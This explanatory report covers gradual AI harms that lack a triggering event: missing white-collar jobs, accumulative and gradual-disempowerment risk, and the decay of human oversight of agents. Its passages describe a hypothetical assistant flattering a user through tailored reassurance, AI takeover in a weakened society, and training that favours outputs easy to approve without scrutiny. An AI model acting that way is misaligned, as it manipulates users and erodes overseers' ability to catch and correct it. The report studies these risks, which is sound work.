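# Gradual AI harms that never produce a triggering event

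## What a gradual harm is and why a missing event matters

A gradual harm builds up through many small changes, spread over people and time, none of which stands out as the cause. Artificial intelligence (AI) may cause such harm. People who supervise AI systems may check the output a little less carefully each month, users may let AI make decisions they once made themselves, and machine-written text may slowly crowd out reliable sources on the internet. Governments tend to act after accidents and scandals, and a gradual harm may never produce either.

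### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. That trend would have led to about 33.4 million jobs, compared with the actual total of about 31.9 million. The report came from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a new nonprofit with more than $500 million to spend on training people for a more automated economy (Fortune, 2026). According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place," so layoffs do not explain the gap.

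Unlike a layoff, a job that no firm ever advertised has no date, employer or list of names. The monthly changes are also tiny. In June, Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) put the loss in core white-collar sectors at an average of 19,000 jobs a month since April 2023, out of some 34 million, or about one job in 1,800 each month.

The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Since April 2023, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Measured against the 2005–19 path, the shortfall is 1.5 million. In the decade that ended in April 2023, the core sectors added 49,000 jobs a month by Axios' count, and projecting that rate forward three years gives a gap of nearly 2.5 million. That decade includes the pandemic hiring boom, however, so it probably overstates the trend. None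 of these figures is wrong, but any count of the missing jobs requires choosing a baseline, and a sceptic can always choose a different one.

AI may have caused some of the shortfall, but the researchers also name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible causes. A comparison between industries points towards AI. Where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while in the broader economy it hardly moved. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, had already found a similar pattern in the records of ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment fell by 16 percent in relative terms, after controlling for shocks that hit whole firms, while employment of experienced workers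 held steady.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for harm from AI by comparing unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 with unemployment among graduates in earlier summers, older graduates and young people without a degree. Unemployment among the recent graduates did not rise significantly, even when the count included people who said they wanted a job but are left out of the usual rate.

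Both results can be true. If a graduate can't get hired by a software firm and works in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation falls but the unemployment rate stays the same. Yet more than three years into the decline, Fairlie and Wu described a debate with no consensus on how large AI's effects are or when they would begin. Economists are still arguing about whether the harm has happened, whereas after a factory explosion people argue about who was at fault.

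### Triggering events, warning shots and focusing events

The jobs example lacks a triggering event, which is a discrete occurrence, such as an accident or a scandal, that sets off a response. Writers on AI safety often hope for a kind of triggering event they call a warning shot, in which an AI system causes limited harm that is visible enough to prompt action before a catastrophe. This hope rests on the assumption that something small and visible will go wrong before something large does.

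Political scientists have a more developed concept, the focusing event, which is a sudden event that moves a known problem up the public agenda. The standard work, Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster*, covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such disasters lead citizens and policymakers to pay more attention to a problem, and often to press for solutions. Birkland set out to explain why only some disasters change the agenda and eventually the law. An event can therefore focus attention without triggering any response.

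Whether a gradual harm can have a focusing event depends on how broadly the term is defined. The political scientist John Kingdon, who introduced the concept, included crises and disasters, powerful symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. Under his definition, a gradual loss of jobs could still have a focusing event. A senator whose daughter sends out two hundred applications and hears nothing, for example, might be moved to act when no statistic had persuaded anyone to. In a later paper, Birkland argues that Kingdon's account was too broad and favours reserving the term for sudden, unpredictable events that displace other business from the agenda. The narrower concept is easier to study, but it excludes gradual harms almost by definition, so their exclusion shouldn't be taken as a finding about politics. The more important question is whether symbols and personal experience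 influence policymakers as strongly as disasters do in practice.

### Creeping crises

In crisis management research, *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat, developing over time and across places, to something that most people value or that keeps them alive. Smaller precursor events hint at what is coming, politicians and the public pay the threat more attention at some times than at others, and the authorities deal with it only in part or not well enough. Its examples include antibiotic resistance, climate change and the build-up of personal data in the hands of companies and governments.

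The idea grew out of an earlier typology by 't Hart and Boin, which sorts crises by how quickly they begin and how quickly they end.

| | Fast closure | Slow closure |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast onset** | Fast-burning | Long-shadow |
| **Slow onset** | Cathartic | Slow-burning, or creeping |

A fast-burning crisis has a clear start and finish, and the Cuban Missile Crisis is the textbook example. A long-shadow crisis starts suddenly and then lingers. A cathartic crisis builds for a long time, comes to a head and soon ends. A creeping crisis has no clear beginning or end and may flare up repeatedly in between. Gradual AI harms have a slow onset by definition, and the difficult ones never come to a head.

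Boin and colleagues track a creeping crisis with two variables. The first is the development of the threat, meaning how much potential for damage has accumulated and how fast. They treat this as objective, and it can grow unevenly, stall or reverse. The second is attention, which depends on perception and differs between audiences. Citizens may worry about a threat when ministers don't, and a symbolic gesture may calm some people and alarm others. Boin and colleagues describe two cases that show how independently the variables can change. AIDS had been killing Americans for years before the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, and the Reagan administration began to treat the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis only after his death. Experts in the Netherlands had warned about organised crime for years before politicians made it a priority, which they did after an assassin shot the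 lawyer Derk Wiersum outside his Amsterdam home in September 2019.

In each case the event was tiny compared with the harm. One more death added almost nothing to the toll of AIDS, but it gave people a person to associate with the disease, and attention jumped even though the threat continued on the same course. A triggering event therefore does not need to be large, but people must be able to recognise it as an instance of the problem. The missing jobs provide no such event, because people cannot recognise any particular unfilled post as caused by AI.

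Smaller incidents do not always draw lasting attention to a gradual harm. Boin and colleagues point out that when officials deal effectively with an early symptom, attention may fade and the threat can grow again unnoticed. A company that fixes one embarrassing chatbot reply may end public discussion of how a year of such replies affects people.

The creeping crisis framework should be used with some care for two reasons. First, its definition includes the judgement that authorities have done too little. A list of creeping crises therefore cannot serve as evidence that slow threats get too little attention, because threats that got enough are left off the list. Second, the boundary of the category is unclear. The article classes COVID-19 as a creeping crisis, yet it also groups epidemics with explosions and earthquakes as events that leave little room for differing interpretations. The framework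 is better for describing mismatches between threat and attention than for predicting which slow trends will turn out to be dangerous. A gradual harm, as defined above, can be even harder to notice than a creeping crisis, since it need not produce any precursor events.

### Why accumulating AI harm is hard to see

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) builds on earlier work on accumulative risk, but focuses mostly on what happens between people and AI systems over repeated use. Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller AI harms weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer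 who read any one reply would approve it. Over many sessions, however, the assistant keeps validating the same account, learns which explanations the user accepts, and tailors its reassurance to fit. The paper does not suggest that every system behaves this way.

They give three reasons why such harm attracts little notice. One is that it is less salient. An engineer can copy, share and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow loss of willingness to consider other views leaves nothing similar to examine.

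Attributing a gradual harm to AI is even harder. If a user grows more isolated while talking to an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the isolation may have driven the user to the assistant, or both. The correlation alone doesn't show which. The same problem arises with institutions, because their decisions reflect AI recommendations along with everything else about how they work. Economists face an especially clear case of it in trying to separate the effect of AI on hiring from the effect of interest rates.

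The remaining reason is that change in people is harder to measure than a model's outputs. A test of outputs has a target behaviour and a scoring procedure that others can repeat. Researchers studying change in people have to choose an outcome, a duration, a baseline and a size of change that matters, and reasonable people will choose differently. Averages can hide a subgroup that is doing badly, but researchers who search through subgroups will also find spurious results unless the study guards against them.

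The paper derives its "trajectory neglect thesis" from these. The thesis is that safety assessments that concentrate on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents will underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. It rejects the inference from "we sampled the outputs and found nothing unacceptable" to "the system is safe for sustained use," because evidence about single replies, or about the last reply in a conversation, is not evidence about a year of them.

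Li and colleagues argue that safety assessments can miss harms that accumulate gradually, but they do not claim that repeated use of AI is harmful or rank accumulating harms above sudden catastrophes. They note that repetition can strengthen learning, that good advice is supposed to change what people believe and do, and that studies of AI companions have recorded momentary falls in loneliness. They present as a hypothesis the idea that chatbots link observing users and influencing them more tightly than social media feeds do. Anyone who alleges a gradual harm must name the bad outcome and then show its connection to AI use. The paper does not show which harms are being missed, and there may be less to find than worried people suppose.

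### The case that events drive governance

Low visibility would matter less if governments regularly acted on foresight. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, that they rarely do. In their view, international rules on AI have stalled because the main players want incompatible things. The United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and middle powers want access to the technology more than limits on it. Regulators also have a fraction of the money and expertise of the companies they would regulate. Better summits will not fix these problems, but a crisis might.

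The paper's evidence is historical. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and the Basel III rules for banks. Experts had long understood the risks in both fields, but political resistance gave way only after a visible failure. The paper also proposes a mechanism: a crisis shortens the time for decisions, weakens the actors who would otherwise veto them, and makes coordination look like a solution instead of a burden. Drawing on Birkland's work, it describes focusing events as rare, highly visible shocks that concentrate harm. The opportunity for action is temporary, because attention moves on and interest groups resume their opposition.

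Wilkinson and colleagues advise preparing draft treaties and technical tools now, so that the response to an AI crisis is not badly improvised. They do not claim that crises are desirable or that they reliably lead to good rules, and they treat the response to COVID-19 as a cautionary tale.

The paper's three detailed historical case studies (the financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19) are all crises. They can show that crises sometimes lead to new rules, but not how often new rules arrive without one. This weakens the historical argument, because one would need that number to say "rarely" with confidence. The claim is plausible, and the mechanism behind it makes sense, but it describes a tendency rather than a universal law.

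Even a tendency is enough to create a problem, which one can put as a short argument:

- Governments accept binding limits on a technology mainly after a focusing event.
- Some AI harms will build up without producing one.
- So those harms will mostly meet weak rules, late rules or none.

The Chatham House advice offers little help with gradual harms. It covers frozen financial markets, autonomous weapons that cross a red line, and AI systems that escape human control. It treats slow stresses mainly as conditions that become dangerous when a fast-moving trigger occurs, so it does not plan for harms that never meet a trigger. This gap could matter a great deal if some slow harms end very badly, as in gradual disempowerment, where humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation.

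Slow harms may usually produce a triggering event eventually, as AIDS did. But by then the damage may already be hard to undo, and people will have been harmed in the years before the event.

Waiting for an event has some justification, because an accident shows that the danger is real and usually gives some indication of the cause. A government that acted on every worrying trend would spend much of its effort on trends that reverse by themselves or have nothing to do with the suspected cause. If interest rates explain a loss of jobs, for example, a law on AI in hiring will not bring any of them back. Anyone who wants action without an event therefore has to find something else that can prove the harm and prompt a response.

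The obvious substitute for a triggering event is a number. An indicator is a quantity that someone measures repeatedly to track a harm or its causes. A threshold is a value of the indicator chosen in advance, and it becomes a trigger point once a named actor has attached a required action to it. The white-collar shortfall is so far only an indicator, and no law requires anyone to act if it reaches two million.

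## How gradual AI harm could end in catastrophe

A country can survive 1.5 million missing jobs, but gradual harms would matter far more if they could end in an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University thinks many smaller harms could weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. Jan Kulveit and five co-authors think people could gradually lose their influence over society without any shock.

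### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing about existential risk from AI describes a sudden end. In a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, someone gives a superintelligent system the goal of making paperclips. The system gathers more and more resources and gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain usable material. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this decisive risk, the risk of catastrophe from one abrupt, large event.

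The philosopher Toby Ord defines a catastrophe as sudden. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he describes a catastrophe as a single decisive event and an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history", when humanity failed.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis describes another route to catastrophe, in which smaller harms wear down society's resilience, its ability to absorb damage and recover. Eventually, a shock that a more resilient society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this shock a "triggering event", but this report uses "shock" to avoid confusion with an event that triggers a response to a problem. She compares the process to climate change, in which individual emissions seem minor but together they cause the damage.

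Kasirzadeh disagrees with Ord less than it seems, because her scenario also ends in a collapse that survivors could date. But she rejects the idea that humanity failed at that moment. On her account, the failure had been going on for years, and a government that guarded only against the final event would start too late.

Her method comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. Harm moves through a system in four steps. First, something such as a bug in an AI model disturbs one part. The disturbance then spreads to connected parts, such as other software that relies on the model's output. Next, it grows because each system builds on the errors of the last or the effects loop back to where they began. Finally, the whole system may reach a threshold where a small extra push abruptly changes its state, like a glass that shatters under rising pressure.

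Accumulative harm comes from many ordinary AI systems, each of which affects only some parts of society. These harms worsen one another, and society becomes less able to correct itself. In one of Kasirzadeh's examples, a government increases AI surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken as the cycle repeats. A superintelligence, by contrast, would be a single source of disturbance with access to every important system, and nothing around it would limit it the way scarce prey limits predators.

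### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

In this world, AI-made propaganda has damaged public debate so badly that people can hardly reason together. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens, who have learned to censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has been inadequate, partly because companies resisted the taxes that would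 have paid for it.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Small errors in AI systems, tolerable in normal times, spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with problems at home to coordinate with each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

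The story shows well how harms could connect, but it fits the hypothesis imperfectly. Kasirzadeh writes that once systems are fragile enough, a modest disturbance could set off the collapse. The story instead uses a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. In the years before the attack, nobody could overlook the loss of 40 percent of jobs, and each cyberattack is more sophisticated than the last. The story therefore supports the claim that people will treat plenty of warnings as separate problems, which is weaker than the claim that no warning will come, and easier to believe.

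Kasirzadeh's claim that the collapse would be "unrecoverable" needs more support. She acknowledges that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is so tightly connected that a failure in one region quickly becomes global, as COVID-19 did. Most of the world recovered from the pandemic, however, so it is evidence that shocks spread fast, not that societies cannot recover from them.

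### A small model of falling resilience

Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points and falls by 4 a year (the numbers are invented). At some point a shock removes 60 points, and the society recovers only if at least 20 remain.

| Year of the shock | Resilience before | Resilience after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 36 | Recovery |
| 5 | 80 | 20 | Recovery |
| 6 | 76 | 16 | Collapse |

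The society loses 4 points between year 5 and year 6, as it did in every earlier year, so an official who looked only at year 6 would find nothing alarming. Without a shock, resilience would not fall below 20 until year 21, so the society could carry on for about fifteen years after losing the ability to survive a shock of 60. During that time, smaller shocks would falsely reassure people. A shock of 30 in year 6 would leave 46 points, and people might well cite that as proof that the system works.

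Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics describes the same pattern in banking. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Until reserves reached a tipping point, a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. Her commentary, *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, responds to the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban on dangerous AI. Vredenburgh agrees where the risk is decisive, but she finds the argument less convincing for at least some accumulative risks.

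The 2007–08 financial crisis led to new rules, as the Chatham House paper recounts. The banking analogy therefore supports only half of the accumulative hypothesis. It shows that a system's weakness can stay hidden until a large shock, but governments could still rescue the banks and regulate them after this one. Kasirzadeh's scenario requires a shock that also destroys this ability.

Central banks now use stress tests to estimate how a bank's finances would hold up under a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants comparable ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI, and says that researchers still have to develop them. In the invented example, a stress test would estimate each year how much would be left after a shock of 60. That amount would fall from 36 to 20 over the first five years, while the society carried on as normal.

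Governments that want to act early face a further difficulty. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, they should avoid policies that carry a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh, drawing on work by Johanna Thoma, points out that the principle does not specify whether to judge decisions one at a time or as a series. Each new use of AI may add a tiny risk and a substantial benefit. A regulator could correctly apply the principle to each use separately, and would then approve them all. Applying it to all the uses together would also be correct, but might lead the regulator to stop. Vredenburgh expects politicians to judge decisions one at a time, given how they have handled climate change.

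### Gradual disempowerment

In Kulveit's scenario, nothing has to break. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) starts from an explanation of why economies, states and cultures have mostly served human interests. People have some explicit control over them, through voting and through what they buy. But institutions have also needed people, as workers, taxpayers, officials and artists, and this need has kept them roughly in line with what people want. The argument then runs as follows:

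- AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including decision-making, art and companionship.
- Organisations that keep people in these roles lose ground to organisations that replace them.
- Institutions can then grow without human participation, so they have less reason to look after people.
- People who want to reverse the change have less and less economic and political power with which to do it.

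The pressures in different parts of society reinforce one another. If voters ask the state to protect human jobs, for example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on influencing politicians and public opinion. This helps them replace more workers and become richer still. A state that raises most of its revenue by taxing AI profits also has little financial reason to listen to citizens who pay hardly any tax. Kulveit and colleagues count the loss of influence as an existential catastrophe because it would be global and permanent. They think it could plausibly end in extinction because people need substantial resources to flourish.

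This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted and none sought power or plotted together. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described an earlier version of this idea in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which describes how misaligned AI could lead to humanity "going out with a whimper". The Effective Altruism Forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* presents Kulveit's paper as an expansion of Christiano's prediction that adds detail on the incentives to replace people and the feedback loops that would make resistance difficult.

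*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual disempowerment as a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, people lose economically viable jobs, and eventually they cannot pay for basic needs. The "event" in this chart is the displacement of human labour, which could take decades and would have no particular date. Much of the protection would have to come after AI systems were in use, through managing how society adopts them and making sure that people's needs are met, which a safety test before release could not do.

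The weakest step in the argument is probably the claim that institutions that no longer need people will stop serving them. Rich countries pay pensions to millions of citizens who will never work again, so economic usefulness cannot be the only reason institutions serve people. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that they belong to families and parties whose other members still have economic power. Nobody has seen what happens to pensions when almost nobody's work is needed. The argument is much stronger as a reason to doubt that existing protections would hold than as a forecast that they will fail. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the problem from a career advice organisation, also notes disagreement about how serious the problem is.

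Neither scenario can be relied on to give a warning. Kasirzadeh's ends with an event, but that event is the collapse itself, so it comes too late. Gradual disempowerment need not involve an event. It may have a point of no return, after which people lack the power to take back control, but nobody might be able to date that point even in hindsight. Gradual disempowerment is therefore hard to reconcile with Ord's picture of a decisive moment. It fits better with his broader definition of existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which also covers a permanent dictatorship under which everyone stays alive.

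### Harms that weaken the response

Neither scenario can progress far if society repairs each harm as it appears. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), Adam Bales of the University of Oxford gives reasons why it might not. Bales defines a polycrisis as a set of harms that interact and so do much more damage together than they would separately. Bales looks for ways in which some of these harms reduce society's general capacity to deal with the rest, rather than working through pairs of harms.

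Unemployment and inequality could break the social contract. More people would compete for a place in the elite, and those who failed could lead a popular revolt against those who succeeded, leaving the state unstable and less capable. Repeated emergencies could also exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 did by leaving the British health system with little spare capacity. Wealthy people might not notice the damage, since a closed public hospital matters less to a patient who can afford a private one. Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

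Such a society could end up with very few people holding power, or with AI systems making most of the important decisions. Bales expects those systems to be best at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. A government's AI might increase economic output through heavily polluting industry, for example, even if people ended up worse off. An outright AI takeover would also be easier, because AI systems would already hold more power and people would be less able to organise against them. Gradual harm can therefore make decisive risk worse, and a policy aimed at only one may miss part of the danger.

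Bales does not claim that any of this is likely. He compares his work to NASA's study of possible failures before a space mission, and he deliberately leaves out the ways AI might help. In a footnote, he grants that dramatic AI accidents might encourage careful regulation, which could reduce other AI harms too, but he sets this possibility aside because he is studying the worst case. If he is right, regulation could reduce a gradual harm that never produced a triggering event of its own. For example, a law passed after an AI cyberattack might require audits that also slowed the loss of human oversight, if legislators wrote it broadly enough.

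### Would people fight back?

In both scenarios, people do little to resist what happens to them. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this makes the scenarios implausible, because they include reinforcing feedback, in which a change causes more of itself, but leave out balancing feedback, in which a change provokes something that counteracts it. An example of balancing feedback is a thermostat turning off the heating in a warm room, and the political equivalent would be a backlash.

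According to Jedlička, the scenarios ignore how people interpret events. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that makes it fail, even if its finances were sound. Similarly, whom the public blames for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused it. This is a reason to doubt that gradual harms escape a response because nobody can prove their cause. Voters can blame AI for layoffs before economists have separated its effects from those of interest rates.

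Jedlička also thinks that people would organise against AI. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023, the American screenwriters' union went on strike and demanded protection from AI. The workers AI now threatens are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier victims of automation. People whose livelihoods depend on AI would probably organise to defend it. Countries would also respond differently, since the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy give them ways to slow or redirect AI that the United States lacks. Jedlička expects that society might change abruptly in anticipation of a technological breakthrough, and calls this a "social singularity".

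The objection also applies to the invented example, where resilience falls by 4 points every year because nobody repairs anything. If people restore 1 point a year, the society survives the shock through year 6 but collapses in year 7. If they restore 3, it remains safe through year 20. It stays safe indefinitely only if they restore all 4. Whether balancing feedback prevents collapse therefore depends on its strength. Jedlička shows convincingly that there would be some such feedback, but does not estimate how strong it would be.

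The papers he criticises contain parts of an answer. Kasirzadeh draws the path to collapse as a zigzag to allow for local recoveries along a worsening trend, and she says that society's capacity for self-correction shrinks as harms accumulate. She also asks, as an open question, how to recognise when balancing feedback can no longer contain the process. So the charge that she considers only reinforcing feedback is too strong. It is fairer as a criticism of her story about 2040, in which no election or protest movement changes the course of events before the power goes out.

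Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and answer "Not necessarily." Pressure on one part of society spreads to the others, so people cannot simply use the state to protect their place in the economy. AI may also give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which would make it harder for citizens to coordinate. As Jedlička notes, the paper discusses open revolt only briefly and assumes that security forces equipped with AI would contain it.

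Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so much depends on when people mobilise. If they do so while companies and governments still depend on them, Jedlička's history is a fair guide and gradual disempowerment may never get far. Once that dependence has gone, they will have lost their main source of leverage. The historical cases can't show which outcome to expect, because in all of them the economy still needed human labour, and even then the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Researchers have found signs of disempowerment in individual chatbot conversations, but these are weak evidence about the bargaining power of a whole workforce. Whether people notice slow change in time is a question for psychology.

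Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out, apparently from nowhere. Gradual disempowerment would then produce a triggering event, but it might come as late as the blackouts in Kasirzadeh's story.

### What 272 experts expected

There are no past cases to count, so estimates of these risks depend on judgement. One recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), collected judgements from 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers in later rounds. For each of 24 AI risks, experts who knew the field divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

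Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome if companies and governments took no additional measures. Even with practical, cost-effective measures in place, they gave every risk at least a 5 percent chance. The 24 risks include loss of human agency and overreliance on AI, the two closest to the harms in Kulveit's scenario. Neither was among the five most severe risks, which included dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the centralisation of power.

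Overreliance ranked eighth when all the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have picked risks outside their own fields because those risks were prominent, or that they cared about something the severity scale does not fully capture.

The scale may well understate gradual harms. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. The scale covered ten areas, including privacy, civil rights and democratic norms, but none was about losing skills or becoming dependent on AI. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the thresholds than a gradual social change doing so. A five-year limit also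 leaves out most of the damage from any harm that takes twenty years to develop.

The dollar threshold can also err in the opposite direction, by counting a disputed harm as a catastrophe. At an assumed salary of $70,000, 1.5 million missing jobs come to $105 billion in lost pay each year, before subtracting what the affected workers earn elsewhere. That would meet the threshold, even though economists still disagree about whether AI has harmed employment in the country at all.

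Some slow harms scored highly. Experts gave the centralisation of power an 18 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome without new measures and 11 percent with them. They also gave inequality and unemployment an 11 percent chance with measures in place. Perhaps these harms were easier to rate because the scale includes lost income and authoritarian rule, but not a population forgetting how to check its machines.

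The percentages may be too high. Many of the experts work on AI risk and some nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. If the experts generally overestimated, all 24 figures would be inflated, but their order might not change. The low rank of overreliance is a separate problem, because even perfectly calibrated experts would rank a harm too low if the scale left out most of its effects.

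## Human oversight of AI: fading review and lost skill

The severity scale in Saeri and colleagues' survey did not cover lost skills. One skill that people could lose is the ability to check an AI system's work, which many safety plans depend on. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But a reviewer can go on approving outputs while slowly losing the ability to recognise a bad one.

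### How checking fades

Suppose a company buys an AI system and tells its staff to check everything it produces. The system performs well, so staff seldom find errors. They begin to skim, or managers tell them to check only a sample. Because they now rarely do the work themselves or even look at it closely, they lose some of the skill they would need to spot an error, which researchers call deskilling. When the system later makes a serious mistake, nobody notices, so light checking still appears to be enough from the company's records.

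This can happen without anyone being lazy, as an example with invented numbers shows. A system makes 50 errors in 1,000 pieces of work, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of them. A full check therefore finds 40 errors, or one for every 25 pieces. A better version of the system makes only 10 errors. The same reviewer would find 8, or one for every 125 pieces, so each error found takes five times as much work. The company sensibly spends less on checking, the reviewer gets out of practice, and the share of errors caught falls to 20 percent.

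| Situation | AI errors per 1,000 | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, practised reviewer | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| Better system, rusty reviewer | 10 | 20% | 8 |
| Better system on unfamiliar work, rusty reviewer | 50 | 20% | 40 |

Customers are slightly better off after the change, since 8 errors reach them instead of 10. The lost skill harms them only when the system is given unfamiliar work and its error rate rises back to its old level. Then 40 errors reach them, four times the original 10.

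Lisanne Bainbridge described the core of this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator is supposed to take over when the machine fails.

### Supervising AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's irony to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps of a task, such as editing files and running programs, with little human direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and that the way companies build and use agents makes this worse.

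Someone who works with an agent has to pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps stopping to ask for permission. Many users respond by approving whatever comes up, which Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the knowledge they need to judge the agent's work. People who learn a job with an agent may never acquire that knowledge.

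Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite a study that recorded weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and a year-long study of cancer specialists, which Passi co-wrote and which is discussed below.

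Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, and a tired overseer may approve anything that reads fluently. Training on those approvals could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve without scrutiny, which would make the next overseer's job harder. They present this as a risk and do not claim that researchers have observed it in a deployed agent.

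One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds to authorise those actions. Agents are also changing faster than people can get used to them. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem, but users rarely study explanations closely, and a wrong explanation can make them trust a wrong answer more. A third is that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They answer that safety rules rely on oversight today.

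Much of the evidence concerns people who used AI to do a task, not people who spent months supervising agents. It is therefore stronger evidence that people lose skills they stop practising than that supervision itself does damage. Weaker brain connectivity while writing an essay with AI help also does not show that the writer has lost an ability.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested oversight more directly. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In another two it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the last two a silent defect, an error that the checks missed. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

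Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers whether they feel sure would not reveal much. Asking how carefully they had checked was somewhat more useful, because participants rated their thoroughness higher on tasks where they caught the defect. They also spent 10.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

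A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, even a triggering event may restore attention only until the next success.

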